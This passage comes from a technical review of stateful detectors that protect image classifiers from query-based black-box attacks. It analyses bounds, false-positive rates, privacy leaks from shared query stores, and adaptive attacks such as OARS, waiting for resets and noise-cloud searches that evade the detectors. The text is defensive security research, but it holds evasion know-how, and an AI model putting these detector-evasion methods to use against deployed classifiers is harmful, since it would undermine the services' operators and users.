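where R is the chance that the detector flags a noisy copy, F is the false positive rate, β is the standard deviation of the attacker's noise, d is the number of values in the image, and Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z.

The last step of the proof contains an error that leaves the bound true but very loose. The toy detector misses a copy of an image at the centre of its cell if the noise moves at least one value by more than 0.5. The formula instead uses the much smaller chance that the noise moves every value that far. Take an image with two values, β = 0.5 and F = 0.1%. Each value moves by more than 0.5 with probability 0.32, so both do with probability 0.10 and at least one does with probability 0.53. The printed bound on detection is therefore 90%, and the corrected one is 47%. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072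 values, the printed bound is almost 100% at β = 0.5, while the corrected bound falls to about 50% at a β of only 0.14.

The general version of the theorem allows any detector that describes an image x by a list of numbers H(x), provided that distances between descriptions stay roughly in proportion to distances between images:

L · ‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ ‖H(x₁) − H(x₂)‖ ≤ U · ‖x₁ − x₂‖

L and U are constants, and the detector flags a query whose description lies within a threshold τ of an earlier one. The argument then has three steps:

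1. The detector can flag a noisy copy only if the noise has length τ/L or less.
2. Two natural images closer than τ/U always collide, so F is at least the share of such pairs. If M is the mean distance between two natural images, Markov's inequality says that at most a share M·U/τ of pairs lie further apart than τ/U. It follows that τ can be no larger than M·U/(1 − F).
3. R is therefore at most the chance that the noise has length (U/L) · M/(1 − F) or less.

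The length of Gaussian noise has a known distribution, so Hooda and colleagues can write the result as

R ≤ γ(d/2, r²/2) / Γ(d/2), with r = (U/L) · (M/β) · 1/(1 − F)

Γ is the gamma function and γ is the lower incomplete gamma function, so the ratio is a probability. The bound falls if the operator allows fewer false alarms, if the attacker uses wider noise, or if natural images lie closer together. It rises with U/L.

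The theorem gives the direction of each effect but almost no information about its size. Suppose two random CIFAR-10 pictures differ by 0.3 per value. M is then 0.3 × √3,072 ≈ 16.6. Noise with β = 0.01, which was enough to get past Blacklight, has a length of about 0.55, so the bound is effectively 100%. Even with U equal to L, the bound falls to half only when β reaches about 0.3, where the noise is as large as the difference between two unrelated pictures. Raising the false positive rate from 0.1% to 1% moves this β from 0.3003 to 0.3030. The bound is loose mostly because Markov's inequality uses only the mean distance, while false alarms come from the few pairs of natural images that are unusually close.

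The assumption about H is also very hard to satisfy. If L is greater than zero, it requires that two different images never have the same description. The 2019 encoder reduces 3,072 numbers to 256, and no continuous function can do that without giving some different images the same description. The hashes of Blacklight and PIHA aren't continuous, as Hooda and colleagues acknowledge.

### The trade-off in experiments

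The experiments in the same paper are better evidence for the trade-off. Hooda and colleagues took a million images from ImageNet and a million from Tiny Images, the collection of nearly 80 million small images that CIFAR-10 comes from. They varied the thresholds of Blacklight and PIHA and recorded how many of these images each detector flagged, extrapolating from 100,000 images for PIHA on ImageNet. They then added noise of four widths to 100 images and recorded how many noisy copies each detector flagged.

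Higher detection rates always came with more false alarms, and wider noise increased the number of false alarms at the same detection rate. PIHA could reach higher detection rates than Blacklight on Tiny Images. On ImageNet, both did badly once β exceeded 0.01, or about 2.6 brightness levels.

Hooda and colleagues also estimated the ratio U/L for the two detectors, using 10,000 pairs of images, each an ImageNet picture and a noisy copy of it. PIHA's distances varied more, which suggests a larger ratio, and PIHA also detected more noisy copies at the same false positive rate. The researchers take this as support for the theorem. But a detector with a larger ratio has a higher upper limit on detection and may not reach it, and with only two detectors the agreement could easily be chance.

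Wider noise also slows the attack. When Hooda and colleagues followed gradients estimated with different noise widths, the wider noise increased the classifier's loss less per step. The main hope for a strict detector is that it might force the attacker to use noise so wide that the search stalls, before honest users suffer too much.

The paper supports this result with the March 2023 paper's flawed theorem about the length of the gradient estimate. Even if the theorem were correct, it would show little, because with 64 noise directions its guarantee fails with a probability of at most 2e⁻⁶⁴ however wide the noise is. Its proof assumes a linear classifier, for which wider noise wouldn't harm the estimate.

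### Measured false positive rates

Chen and colleagues chose the 2019 detector's false positive rate of 0.1% rather than measuring it, and noted that some earlier research on detecting adversarial examples had accepted about 5%. A rate of 0.1% is 50 of the 50,000 pictures in the CIFAR-10 training set. The encoder was trained on these same pictures to push different ones apart, so new pictures may lie closer together. If they do, the real rate would be higher than 0.1%.

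Li and colleagues measured Blacklight's false alarm rate on the test sets of their four tasks and found it was below 0.1% on each at the default threshold. Feng and colleagues later tested Blacklight on about a million Tiny Images. They state the threshold as the share of hashes that differ, so a threshold of 0.5 corresponds to 25 matching hashes and 0.7 to 15.

| Detector | Matching hashes needed | Honest pictures | False positive rate |
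|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 detector | – | 50,000 from CIFAR-10 | 0.1%, set in advance |
| Blacklight, Li and colleagues | about 25 of 50 | 10,000 from CIFAR-10 | 0.0% |
| Blacklight, Li and colleagues | about 15 of 50 | 10,000 from CIFAR-10 | 0.74% |
| Blacklight, Feng and colleagues | about 25 of 50 | about 1 million Tiny Images | 0.2% |
| Blacklight, Feng and colleagues | about 15 of 50 | about 1 million Tiny Images | 0.9% |

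Feng and colleagues tested whether a stricter threshold would stop OARS. The stricter threshold more than quadrupled the false alarms, but each of the six OARS attacks still succeeded on more than 63% of images. The attacks automatically spaced their queries farther apart as the distance threshold rose from 0.3 to 0.5 and then to 0.7.

The earlier rough calculation for Blacklight's fingerprint shows that the operator gains little from the stricter threshold. Two copies of a CIFAR-10 image stop matching when their values differ by about 1.7 brightness levels at the default threshold and about 2.9 at the stricter one, which is still less than a quarter of the perturbation budget of 12.75. The stricter threshold therefore forces the attacker to add only about 1.2 more levels of noise, but it makes an honest user more than four times as likely to get a refusal.

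Combining detectors can also increase false alarms. If Blacklight and PIHA each flagged 0.2% of honest queries, an ensemble that refused any query flagged by either would refuse between 0.2% and 0.4% of them, depending on how often the two flagged the same pictures. Feng and colleagues warn of this increase but don't measure it. On CIFAR-10, OARS attacks succeeded on 63% to 95% of images against the ensemble, compared with 81% to 99% against Blacklight alone.

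An operator could make the 2019 detector stricter by comparing each query with fewer than 50 neighbours, but would then have to lower the distance threshold or accept many more false alarms. The change would leave an attacker fewer queries on each new account before detection could begin. Feng and colleagues found that Square Attack needed only 2 accounts on average and SurFree only 3.

### Refusals per day and the share that are real

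The next calculations use a hypothetical service that receives 10 million queries a day. Li and colleagues write that a classifier may receive millions or tens of millions. If 1 query in 100,000 belongs to an attack, the service receives 100 attack queries a day. A detector with coverage close to Blacklight's against an unmodified HopSkipJump attack would flag about 97 of them.

| False positive rate | Honest queries refused per day | Share of refusals that hit an attack query |
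|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 1.0% |
| 0.2% | 20,000 | 0.5% |
| 0.74% | 74,000 | 0.13% |
| 0.9% | 90,000 | 0.11% |

Even at the lowest false positive rate, 99 of every 100 refusals go to honest users. Catching all 100 attack queries would hardly change this, because honest queries are far more common. For half of the refusals to go to attackers, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.001%, a hundredth of the rate Chen and colleagues chose.

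An operator who only refuses queries doesn't need to know which alarms are real. The low share of real alarms matters if the operator wants to ban somebody or have staff investigate each case. At a false alarm rate of 0.2%, staff would review about 200 honest queries for every attack query. They could save time by looking for long chains of similar queries, since an unmodified attack produces hundreds of linked alarms and a chance resemblance produces only one. This would work less well against OARS, which causes few refusals once it has found a distance between queries that avoids detection.

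False alarms also become more common as the store grows. Suppose that a new honest picture matches any one stored picture with probability q, independently of the others. With m pictures in the store, the chance of at least one match is

1 − (1 − q)ᵐ

The rate of 0.2% for a million stored pictures corresponds to a q of about 2 in a billion. With the same q, the rate would be 2% for 10 million pictures, 18% for 100 million, and 45% for 300 million, which is about the number of images that Facebook's moderation systems handled in a day. For 10,000 pictures it would be 0.002%, which agrees with the 0.0% that Li and colleagues measured.

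However, the formula fails at the stricter threshold. Given the rate of 0.74% for 10,000 pictures, it predicts about 52% for a million, but Feng and colleagues measured 0.9%. The comparison is rough because the two groups used different pictures, but that can hardly explain such a large gap. A likely reason is that the matches aren't independent. If a small group of pictures match one another easily and the rest match almost nothing, a larger store adds few new false alarms.

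Pictures with large plain areas probably trigger more false alarms than most. Li and colleagues had to lengthen Blacklight's window for handwritten digits because of their black backgrounds. Scanned forms, X-rays and product photographs on white also have large plain areas, so a hospital or an online shop could get far more refusals than the average suggests. Before relying on any of these figures, an operator would need to measure the false-alarm rate on the service's own traffic with a full query store.

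### A refused query and a cancelled account

The effect of a given false positive rate on users depends heavily on what the operator does with flagged queries. If a service with a rate of 0.1% refuses flagged queries, an honest user who sends 10,000 queries loses about 10 answers.

If the service cancels the account instead, the user has about a 1 in 22,000 chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰) of keeping it for all 10,000 queries. On average the account would last 1,000 queries. To raise the user's chance to 99%, the operator would need a false positive rate of about 1 in a million, a thousandth of the rate Chen and colleagues used for a detector that cancels accounts.

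This calculation assumes that alarms are spread evenly across users, so its estimate is too high for some and too low for others. Someone whose pictures are all different might never trigger the detector, while someone who photographs the same kind of object every day might lose several accounts. Chen and colleagues also calibrated the rate on a stream of 50,000 pictures. A user who has sent only a few thousand should cause fewer alarms, because each new picture is compared with fewer stored ones.

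A user whose picture is refused can't simply upload it again. In the general design that Feng and colleagues describe, the detector adds every query to the store, so a second upload would match the first exactly. Blacklight would then refuse it until the next reset, which may be a day away. The user could edit the picture until it passes, but attackers do the same in query blinding.

### Honest pictures that look alike

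All these rates come from collections of mostly unrelated pictures. Chen and colleagues imagined one user sending the CIFAR-10 training set in random order, and Li and colleagues drew their non-attack queries at random from standard data sets. Li and colleagues also found that consecutive attack queries were on average 20 to 380 times closer together than 2,000 random pairs of ImageNet pictures. This is good evidence that unrelated photographs rarely cause false alarms, but real customers often send related ones.

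A detector may mistake honest queries for an attack when they resemble one another. A security camera sends pictures of the same car park all day, someone who takes a burst of photographs may upload three of them, and thousands of people may send the same popular image to a content filter. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* gives surveillance camera stills as an example of this. In the bound by Hooda and colleagues, such queries reduce M, the mean distance between natural queries, and with it the best detection an operator can achieve.

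Blacklight might refuse almost every frame from a fixed camera or almost none, depending on the camera and the video compression. The standard data sets don't capture these details. If a passing car covers a fifth of the frame and nothing else changes, somewhat less than 80% of the windows stay the same. Nearly 40 of the 50 hashes should then match the previous frame, so Blacklight would refuse the new one. But a noisy sensor changes every pixel a little between frames, and for an ImageNet-sized picture a change of about 0.7 levels is enough to pass. Video compression removes some of this noise, which makes a match more likely.

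The 2019 detector would probably handle a camera worse. Its encoder was trained to ignore noise and changes in brightness, so 51 frames of one scene could be enough to trigger it. A camera that sends one frame per second would then lose its account within a minute. Three similar shots from a burst shouldn't trigger it, though, because it averages the distance over 50 neighbours. Blacklight needs only one match, so it might refuse the second shot if the photographer held the phone very still.

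An exact copy of an earlier query always collides in Blacklight, whoever sends it. Feng and colleagues cite this in arguing against giving random labels to flagged queries. Somebody who sent the same photograph twice might get a wrong label the second time, which would be a "free" adversarial example with no change to the picture. For exact copies, it would be better to store the classifier's answer and return it again, since an attacker would learn nothing new from it. This doesn't help with a popular image that different phones and websites have compressed slightly differently.

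Few measurements exist for this kind of traffic. The closest is the PRADA experiment described earlier, in which successive pictures of one traffic sign caused many false alarms at the stricter threshold. But PRADA analyzes the distribution of distances between a user's queries, so the result may not apply to Blacklight.

*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* claims a false positive rate of at most 6% for its detector, compared with 42% for other leading detectors. These rates are for finding attacks within sequences that mix honest and attack queries, so they can't be compared directly with Blacklight's 0.2%, which is for single pictures. If 6% applied to single queries, a service that receives 10 million honest queries a day would refuse 600,000 of them.

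An operator could exempt a customer with fixed cameras from the check. But an attacker who took over that customer's account, or signed up as a camera company, would get the exemption too.

### Stored queries and what a shared store reveals

A stateful detector has to keep some record of every query, including those from innocent users. Chen and colleagues warn that storing users' pictures for longer than necessary creates a privacy risk, and give this as one reason to store encodings instead. Encodings reduce the risk but don't remove it, because a thief with both the store and the encoder could encode a particular photograph and check whether anybody had sent it. Blacklight's fingerprints are harder to misuse because the thief would also need the secret salts, which the operator can replace at every reset.

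With a shared store, a person can learn something about other users' queries without breaking in. Feng and colleagues already use this to test for a shared store, since the answer one account gets depends on what another account has sent.

The same dependence can reveal what another user has submitted. Someone who has a copy of a confidential photograph can check whether another person has sent it to the service by uploading it once from a new account. If the service answers normally, nobody has sent that photograph since the last reset. A refusal means either that somebody has sent it or a close copy, or that the service has raised a false alarm.

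The probability that somebody had sent the picture, given a refusal, depends on how likely that was beforehand. With a false positive rate of 0.2% and a prior chance of 1%, a refusal raises the probability to 0.01/(0.01 + 0.99 × 0.002), or about 83%. With a prior chance of 1 in 10,000, a refusal raises it to only about 5%. A low false positive rate is otherwise good for honest users, but it makes this test more reliable.

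The leak is limited because the person needs a near-exact copy of the picture, and a refusal doesn't reveal who sent it. They also get only one try between resets, because their own upload enters the store. These limits protect users less on a small service. If only three hospitals use a medical classifier, learning that one of them has submitted a certain patient's scan may be revealing enough. If the service returned stored answers for exact copies, the test would fail with an identical file, but a slightly altered copy would still be refused.

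Anyone who can predict another user's query can also block it. A competitor could upload a shop's published product photos just after each reset, and the service would refuse the shop's own uploads until the next reset. Chen and colleagues quote a price of $1.50 per thousand queries, so blocking 1,000 photos for a day would cost $1.50.

Separate stores for each account would prevent both the leak and the blocking, because one customer's queries would no longer affect another's answers. Each store would also hold fewer pictures, so there would be fewer chance matches. But an attacker could then divide queries among several accounts, which is why Li and colleagues used a shared store.

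## 2024: two detectors built to withstand adaptive attacks

In 2024, two groups published detectors designed to resist OARS, the method that learns from a detector's refusals. *Query Provenance Analysis for Robust and Efficient Query-based Black-box Attack Defense* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) keeps PIHA's hash but changes how the detector decides. *AdvQDet* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) still compares single pairs of queries, using a more strongly trained encoder. Li, Zhang and colleagues are a different group from the one that designed Blacklight.

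### Judging a group of queries

Li, Zhang and colleagues argue that comparing single pairs of pictures is unstable, because honest users sometimes send two nearly identical pictures and one such pair is enough for a refusal. They argue that it is also easy to evade, because attackers can infer the threshold from refusals, and a stricter threshold would not change this.

They argue that the attacker can't hide the overall pattern so easily. A typical attack spreads queries around an image, then moves to a new image and does the same there. OARS keeps the queries just far enough apart to avoid a collision, but it still sends hundreds of them, and they are much more alike than unrelated photographs are.

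Their detector, Query Provenance Analysis (QPA), records these relationships in a graph, a network of points joined by lines. The word "provenance" comes from computer security, where analysts trace an intrusion back through the files and programs involved. QPA works as follows:

1. It computes the hashes of the new query and finds the most similar stored query. Similarity is the share of hash values that two queries have in common.
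2. If the similarity is at least T, it joins the two queries with a line and gives the line that similarity as its weight. Otherwise it leaves the new query unconnected.
3. It adds up the weights in each connected group. The sum is the group's anomaly score.
4. It applies Grubbs's test, which checks whether the largest of a set of numbers is an outlier. It sets any outlier aside and repeats the test until it finds no more.
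5. It passes outlying groups of more than 15 queries to a neural network, which decides from their weights and shape whether they are attacks.
6. It refuses queries that belong to a group it has judged to be an attack.

The operator starts the graph with about 1,000 unconnected ordinary pictures, so that honest queries are less likely to link to one another. T is the 90th percentile of the similarity between these pictures. In one experiment, 84% of honest queries did not link to any picture.

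### An example with eight queries

Suppose that PIHA refuses a query that shares 80% of its hashes with an earlier one, the setting Li, Zhang and colleagues used for it, and that T is 30%. An attacker sends a photograph A and three noisy copies, B, C and D, which share 70%, 72% and 68% of their hashes with A. The attacker next sends a new image E, which shares 65% with A, and three noisy copies of E, which share 71%, 69% and 70% with E. The copies resemble each other less than they resemble the image they were made from, because each has its own noise.

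No pair reaches 80%, so PIHA would answer all eight queries. QPA joins them with seven lines, and the group's score is

0.70 + 0.72 + 0.68 + 0.65 + 0.71 + 0.69 + 0.70 = 4.85

Meanwhile, a tourist uploads two photos of a church that share 85% of their hashes, and two unrelated honest pictures share 35%. PIHA would refuse the tourist's second photo. In QPA, the two pairs score only 0.85 and 0.35. If QPA averaged the weights instead of summing them, it would rate the tourist as more suspicious than the attacker, at 0.85 against 0.69.

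Grubbs's test subtracts the mean of all the scores from the largest and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose there are also seven unconnected pictures with a score of 0. The ten scores then have a mean of 0.605 and a standard deviation of 1.52, so the attacker's group gets (4.85 − 0.605)/1.52 ≈ 2.80. The critical value for ten scores is 2.41 at the 1% significance level that QPA uses, so the group is an outlier. (The paper's text has the inequality the wrong way round.)

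When the test runs again without the attacker's group, it flags the tourist's pair and then the chance pair. Nearly all the remaining scores are 0, and a single positive score among zeros is always an outlier, however small it is. Grubbs's test therefore flags far too many groups, and QPA relies on the last steps to clear honest users. Here the two honest groups are below the minimum size, so they are cleared. The attacker's group is also too small for now, but it will pass the minimum after eight more queries.

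Step 5 uses a graph neural network, which combines the numbers at each point with those of its neighbours. QPA's information is on the lines, so the detector first turns each line into a point and joins two of these points if their lines share a query. Li, Zhang and colleagues trained a separate network for each data set, using graphs from five runs of each attack and from ordinary queries. In a test with HopSkipJump, removing the network raised the false positive rate from 0% to 5.29% on average. Removing T instead raised it to 1.31% and made the detector fail completely on ImageNet.

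### Results for QPA

Li, Zhang and colleagues tested the detector against the same six attacks that Feng and colleagues used, on MNIST, CIFAR-10, ImageNet and CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits. The table gives the averages for unmodified attacks when 1% of the queries came from an attacker. The PIHA averages leave out MNIST because PIHA's hash needs colour images, and on MNIST QPA used Blacklight's hash instead.

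| | Blacklight | PIHA | QPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection coverage | 71% | 77% | 96% |
| False positive rate | 0.77% | 0.17% | 0.04% |
| Queries up to the first detection | 5.1 | 5.0 | 20.2 |

The gain in coverage comes mainly from the Boundary Attack and SurFree. On ImageNet, Blacklight flagged only 3% of Boundary Attack queries and 5% of SurFree queries, while QPA flagged 99% of both. The Blacklight paper had reported 95% and at least 97% for the same two attacks, but it used targeted versions, whereas Li, Zhang and colleagues used untargeted ones. This may explain much of the difference. An untargeted SurFree attack on ImageNet took only 645 queries on average, so it had less time to reach the stage where queries become very similar.

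The false positive rates are closer than the averages suggest. Blacklight's 0.77% comes almost entirely from one case, the Boundary Attack on MNIST, where it flagged 13% of honest queries. In the other 23 cases, its rate averaged about 0.07%. On CIFAR-10, QPA's rate was about twice Blacklight's, 0.11% compared with 0.05%. Even at a rate of 0.04%, the hypothetical service described earlier would refuse 4,000 honest queries a day.

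QPA has a much clearer advantage when legitimate queries look alike. Li, Zhang and colleagues took 100 face videos from the YouTube Faces dataset and sent every frame as a query. Blacklight wrongly flagged 31.68% of the frames, PIHA 23.66% and QPA 0.23%. The researchers explain that frames vary as the person and lighting change, so they form several scattered clusters, while an attack's queries form one dense cluster. Footage from a fixed camera would be a harder test because its frames barely change.

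They also mixed the first 200 queries from each of four attacks, some of them using OARS, into legitimate traffic. QPA detected 97% of the attack queries when all four attacks started from the same picture and 94% when they started from different ones, with false positive rates of 0.06% and 0.07%.

Even with the graph, QPA was 3.4 to 11 times faster than Blacklight and 1.6 to 4.5 times faster than PIHA across the four data sets. It took 1.9 milliseconds per query on CIFAR-10 and 14.5 on ImageNet. It saves time by keeping only the 20 groups with the highest scores in memory and moving the rest to disk. An attacker might try to fill those 20 places with decoy attacks on other pictures. QPA keeps the links of groups it moves to disk, so this might only delay detection, but Li, Zhang and colleagues didn't test the decoy attack.

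### Waiting for QPA's daily reset

QPA empties its store every 24 hours, so an attacker can wait for each reset, as with Blacklight. Li, Zhang and colleagues calculate that one adversarial example would then take 333 days, because an attack takes 6,721 queries on average and only 20.2 on average can be made before detection.

But an attacker would choose a short attack. By the paper's figures, SurFree needs 167 queries on CIFAR-10 and QPA first detects it after about 45, so the attack would take four days. On ImageNet, Square Attack needs 346 queries and QPA detects it after about 18, so the attack would take 20 days. As with Blacklight, the attacker could also work on many pictures in parallel.

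### AdvQDet's encoder

AdvQDet follows Blacklight in keeping one store for all users and treating a single close match as an attack. Its similarity encoder is new. Wang and colleagues started with the image encoder of CLIP, which OpenAI trained on pictures and their captions. CLIP's training covered so many kinds of pictures that its encoder should work on new data sets, whereas the 2019 detector needed an encoder trained for its own data.

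They adapted the encoder by a method they call adversarial contrastive prompt tuning. CLIP's image encoder divides a picture into patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers, called a token. Prompt tuning adds a few extra tokens, here 20, to those of every picture and adjusts only the extra ones. This is much cheaper than retraining the whole encoder. The training used ImageNet and had these steps:

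1. Make two altered views of each picture, with the random edits that SimCLR uses.
2. Change each view again with PGD, the standard gradient method, by up to 8 brightness levels per pixel value. PGD presumably looks for the change that does most to push the two encodings apart.
3. Adjust the extra tokens so that the two views from step 1 get similar encodings, and so do the two from step 2, while views of different pictures stay apart.

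For a pair of views i and j, the loss is

ℓ(i, j) = −log [ exp(s(i, j)/τ) / Σₖ exp(s(i, k)/τ) ]

Here s is the cosine similarity of two encodings, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. The temperature τ sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity. The sum runs over the other views in the batch, including j. The total loss is the average of the losses for the ordinary pair and the pair changed by PGD.

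Suppose τ is 0.1 and the batch contains only two other views, each with a similarity of 0.2 to view i. If the ordinary pair has a similarity of 0.9, its loss is −log [e⁹/(e⁹ + 2e²)] ≈ 0.002, which training can barely improve. If PGD lowers the similarity to 0.3, the loss rises to −log [e³/(e³ + 2e²)] ≈ 0.55. Training then adjusts the extra tokens until PGD can't separate the pair as easily.

This should help against an attacker who sends noisy copies. Random noise rarely points in the direction that changes the encoding most, so an encoder that withstands the worst change of 8 levels should easily withstand random noise of the same size. However, the training covers only changes of up to 8 levels after ordinary edits, and the queries in an attack can differ by more than that.

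When AdvQDet finds a match, it can return the stored answer for the earlier picture instead of refusing the query. Wang and colleagues argue that this gives the attacker no new information and does little harm to an honest user. Returning a stored answer also makes detection harder to notice than a refusal does. But if the service returns probabilities, an attacker who gets exactly the same numbers for two different pictures will know that the second answer was stored.

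### Results for AdvQDet

Wang and colleagues ran seven attacks on CIFAR-10, German traffic signs, ImageNet, and two collections of photographs, one of flowers and one of pets. The seventh attack was ZOO, an early score-based attack that estimates the gradient from small differences in the scores. Each attack could change any pixel by at most 0.05 and send up to 100,000 queries. The detector flagged a query if its cosine similarity to a stored one was above 0.95 for CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs, or above 0.9 for the other three datasets.

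No unmodified attack succeeded against AdvQDet. It detected 97% of attacks within three queries and 99% within five, compared with 49% and 50% for Blacklight and 32% and 39% for PIHA. On average, the attacks succeeded 1% of the time against Blacklight and 5% against PIHA, though Square Attack succeeded against PIHA on 28% to 30% of images in three of the data sets.

The five-query cut-off makes Blacklight look worse than it is. Blacklight detected none of the HopSkipJump attacks on CIFAR-10 within five queries, but it detected them after 7.3 on average, and none succeeded. AdvQDet needed 2.9 queries. This difference of about four queries matters little, because HopSkipJump took 265 queries against an undefended model. The gap is more important for the Boundary Attack on ImageNet's large photographs, where Blacklight needed 238 queries to detect the attack and AdvQDet needed 3.

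Each encoding takes up 2 kilobytes, or 1 kilobyte at half precision. Wang and colleagues estimate that storing the encodings of 100 queries from each of a million users would take 95 gigabytes at half precision. Comparing one query with a million encodings took 2.6 milliseconds on a graphics card, so comparing it with all 100 million would take about a quarter of a second. They point to approximate search tools that would be faster. They don't report how long the encoder takes to run, though an operator would have to run it on every query.

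The paper also gives no false positive rate, although it criticises earlier detectors for flagging too many honest users when their thresholds are strict. An appendix uses the Gaussian model from Hooda and colleagues' bound to argue that a stronger encoder can detect more attacks without more false alarms. That argument needs to be tested by measurement, because an encoder that ignores small changes may also ignore the small details that distinguish two pictures from honest users. Ali, Azad and colleagues, in *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2026), later found that at a threshold of 0.95, 73% of pictures of an 80 km/h sign collided with pictures of other signs.

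Returning stored answers is risky for such pictures. If AdvQDet wrongly matches a picture of an 80 km/h sign to an earlier one of a 30 km/h sign, it returns the earlier label. The user gets a wrong answer without warning, even though the classifier might have recognised the sign correctly.

### OARS against both detectors

Both groups tested OARS with the same six attacks. The table gives the share of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images on which each attack succeeded.

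| Data and attack | Blacklight, QPA paper | PIHA, QPA paper | QPA | Blacklight, AdvQDet paper | PIHA, AdvQDet paper | AdvQDet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, NES | 99% | 83% | 0% | 97% | 97% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, Boundary | 98% | 90% | 0% | 100% | 94% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, Square | 93% | 99% | 20% | 98% | 100% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, HopSkipJump | 82% | 76% | 5% | 100% | 93% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, QEBA | 98% | 95% | 18% | 98% | 93% | 0% |
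| CIFAR-10, SurFree | 81% | 67% | 6% | 92% | 61% | 0% |
| ImageNet, NES | 100% | 92% | 0% | 89% | 55% | 0% |
| ImageNet, Boundary | 38% | 46% | 0% | 37% | 39% | 0% |
| ImageNet, Square | 84% | 87% | 0% | 83% | 99% | 0% |
| ImageNet, HopSkipJump | 50% | 91% | 0% | 93% | 98% | 0% |
| ImageNet, QEBA | 50% | 96% | 0% | 73% | 100% | 0% |
| ImageNet, SurFree | 93% | 100% | 0% | 87% | 100% | 0% |

Across its four data sets, the QPA paper reports average success rates of 78% against Blacklight, 88% against PIHA and 4% against QPA. At least five of its Blacklight figures match those of Feng and colleagues to the percentage point, so they may not come from an independent repetition. A test by Ali and colleagues independently supports the low rates for the new detectors. OARS with Square Attack succeeded on none of 200 ImageNet pictures against AdvQDet and on 4% against QPA.

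How soon a detector first flags an attack has little to do with whether it stops OARS. In the AdvQDet paper's test on CIFAR-10, Blacklight first detected HopSkipJump after 7.28 queries on average both with and without OARS, because OARS begins to adapt only after the first detection. The attack with OARS still succeeded on every image. AdvQDet stops OARS because it continues to flag the queries when the attacker adds more noise.

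QPA probably succeeds for a similar reason. Once it has classified a group as an attack, it rejects any query that links to the group, and the threshold for a link is only T. In the example above, a suspected attacker faces a limit of 30% instead of 80%. The lower limit rarely affects honest users, because most of their pictures don't belong to a large group. In one run on ImageNet, NES with OARS got past Blacklight after 3,075 queries and PIHA after 2,839, but against QPA it ran out of usable directions after 614. Li, Zhang and colleagues didn't test OARS against PIHA with its threshold lowered to T, so it isn't clear how much of the protection comes from the graph's shape and how much from the stricter limit.

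QPA's remaining failures come from very short attacks. On CIFAR-10, Square Attack and QEBA sometimes found an adversarial example within ten queries, before the group was large enough for QPA to evaluate. Blacklight and AdvQDet don't have this waiting period.

### How hard the adaptive tests were

Li, Zhang and colleagues tested two adaptive attackers, neither of which knew how QPA works. One blinded every query with random rotation, shifting and scaling of preset strength. It succeeded on 0.3% of images against QPA and on about 8% against each of Blacklight and PIHA. Blinding was much more successful in some cases. For example, the Boundary Attack with blinding succeeded on 96% of celebrity portraits against Blacklight. Feng and colleagues had found no successes with query blinding, so whether it works evidently depends on the attack and the images.

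The other attacker used the published OARS code with its default settings. That code can't keep a group small or disguise its shape. An attacker who knew about the minimum of 15 queries might try to split the search into many small groups. Li, Zhang and colleagues argue that larger steps would make attacks fail, but they rely on earlier papers for this and report no test of their own against QPA. They also trained the neural network on runs of the same attacks they used to test it, so the results don't show how it would classify a new attack with a differently shaped graph.

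The choice of distance measure may also have helped QPA. Five of the six attacks limited the straight-line distance, and only NES limited the largest pixel change. Square Attack took 390 queries on CIFAR-10 in these tests, but 17 in the AdvQDet paper, which limited the largest pixel change. That is slightly fewer than the 18 queries after which QPA first detected it.

Wang and colleagues gave their attackers more knowledge. Besides OARS, they tested an attacker who has CLIP's encoder but not the extra tokens, and one who has the complete tuned encoder. After each step of the black-box attack, these attackers take ten PGD steps to make the next query's encoding less like the earlier ones. On ImageNet, the similarity stayed high over the first 50 queries for the attacker with only CLIP's encoder, and fell slightly for the one with the tuned encoder. They count an attack as detected if any query's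 similarity exceeds the threshold, and this happened within the first five queries.

That result is weaker than it sounds, because an attack can continue after it is first detected, as OARS did against Blacklight. Wang and colleagues report neither a success rate nor the share of queries flagged for these two attackers. They add that attacks using full knowledge of the encoder took about 100 times as many queries to converge, but they don't say whether converging meant finding an adversarial example. If it did, an attack as short as Square Attack, which takes 108 queries on ImageNet, would finish after about 10,800, well within the limit of 100,000.

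Neither group tested an attacker who replaces a large part of the image during the search and restores it at the end. The perturbation budget allows this because it applies only to the final image. Ali and colleagues used this method to defeat both detectors in 2026.

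## 2024 to 2026: new attacks on the newer detectors, and a new reply

OARS searches for the least noise that gets a query past a detector. An attacker can also start with noise so wide that no two queries match, provided the search can use the classifier's answers to such noisy queries. *Certifiable Black-Box Attacks with Randomized Adversarial Examples* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), presented at a security conference in October 2024, describes a search of this kind. The attacker looks for a cloud of adversarial examples, with a centre x′ such that x′ plus fresh random noise gets a wrong label with probability at least p.

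### A cloud of noisy images

The attack uses only the classifier's labels and accepts any wrong one. It has four steps:

1. The attacker sends 50 copies of a candidate centre, each with its own Gaussian noise, and counts the wrong labels. A standard formula turns the count into a lower bound Q on the probability of a wrong label, with 99.9% confidence.
2. To find a first centre, the attacker draws random images until one passes this test, then moves towards the original by binary search. Alternatively, the attacker uses a network trained on similar pictures to find a change that distorts the image's features.
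3. The attacker moves the centre closer to the original and repeats the count.
4. The attacker draws the final examples from the cloud. They need no further queries, so the detector has never seen them.

If p is 10%, at least 14 of the 50 copies must get a wrong label before the attacker can be confident that the true rate is 10% or more.

The guarantee concerns the third step. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the centre can move by any δ that satisfies

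‖δ‖ ≤ σ · [Φ⁻¹(Q) − Φ⁻¹(p)]

and the probability of a wrong label stays at least p. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The mathematics comes from randomized smoothing, a method for proving that a classifier's answer stays correct under small changes, and Hong and colleagues use it to prove that the answer stays wrong. The theorem holds for any classifier, but the attacker must get real labels for the noisy copies. A refused query contributes nothing to the count.

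The guaranteed move is very small. Against Blacklight, Hong and colleagues set σ to 0.025 and p to 10%. Even if all 50 copies get a wrong label, Q is only 87%, and the centre can move by 0.025 × (1.13 + 1.28) ≈ 0.06. The finished examples lay 13.7 or 33.1 from their originals, depending on the version of the attack, so most of the movement must come from the second step.

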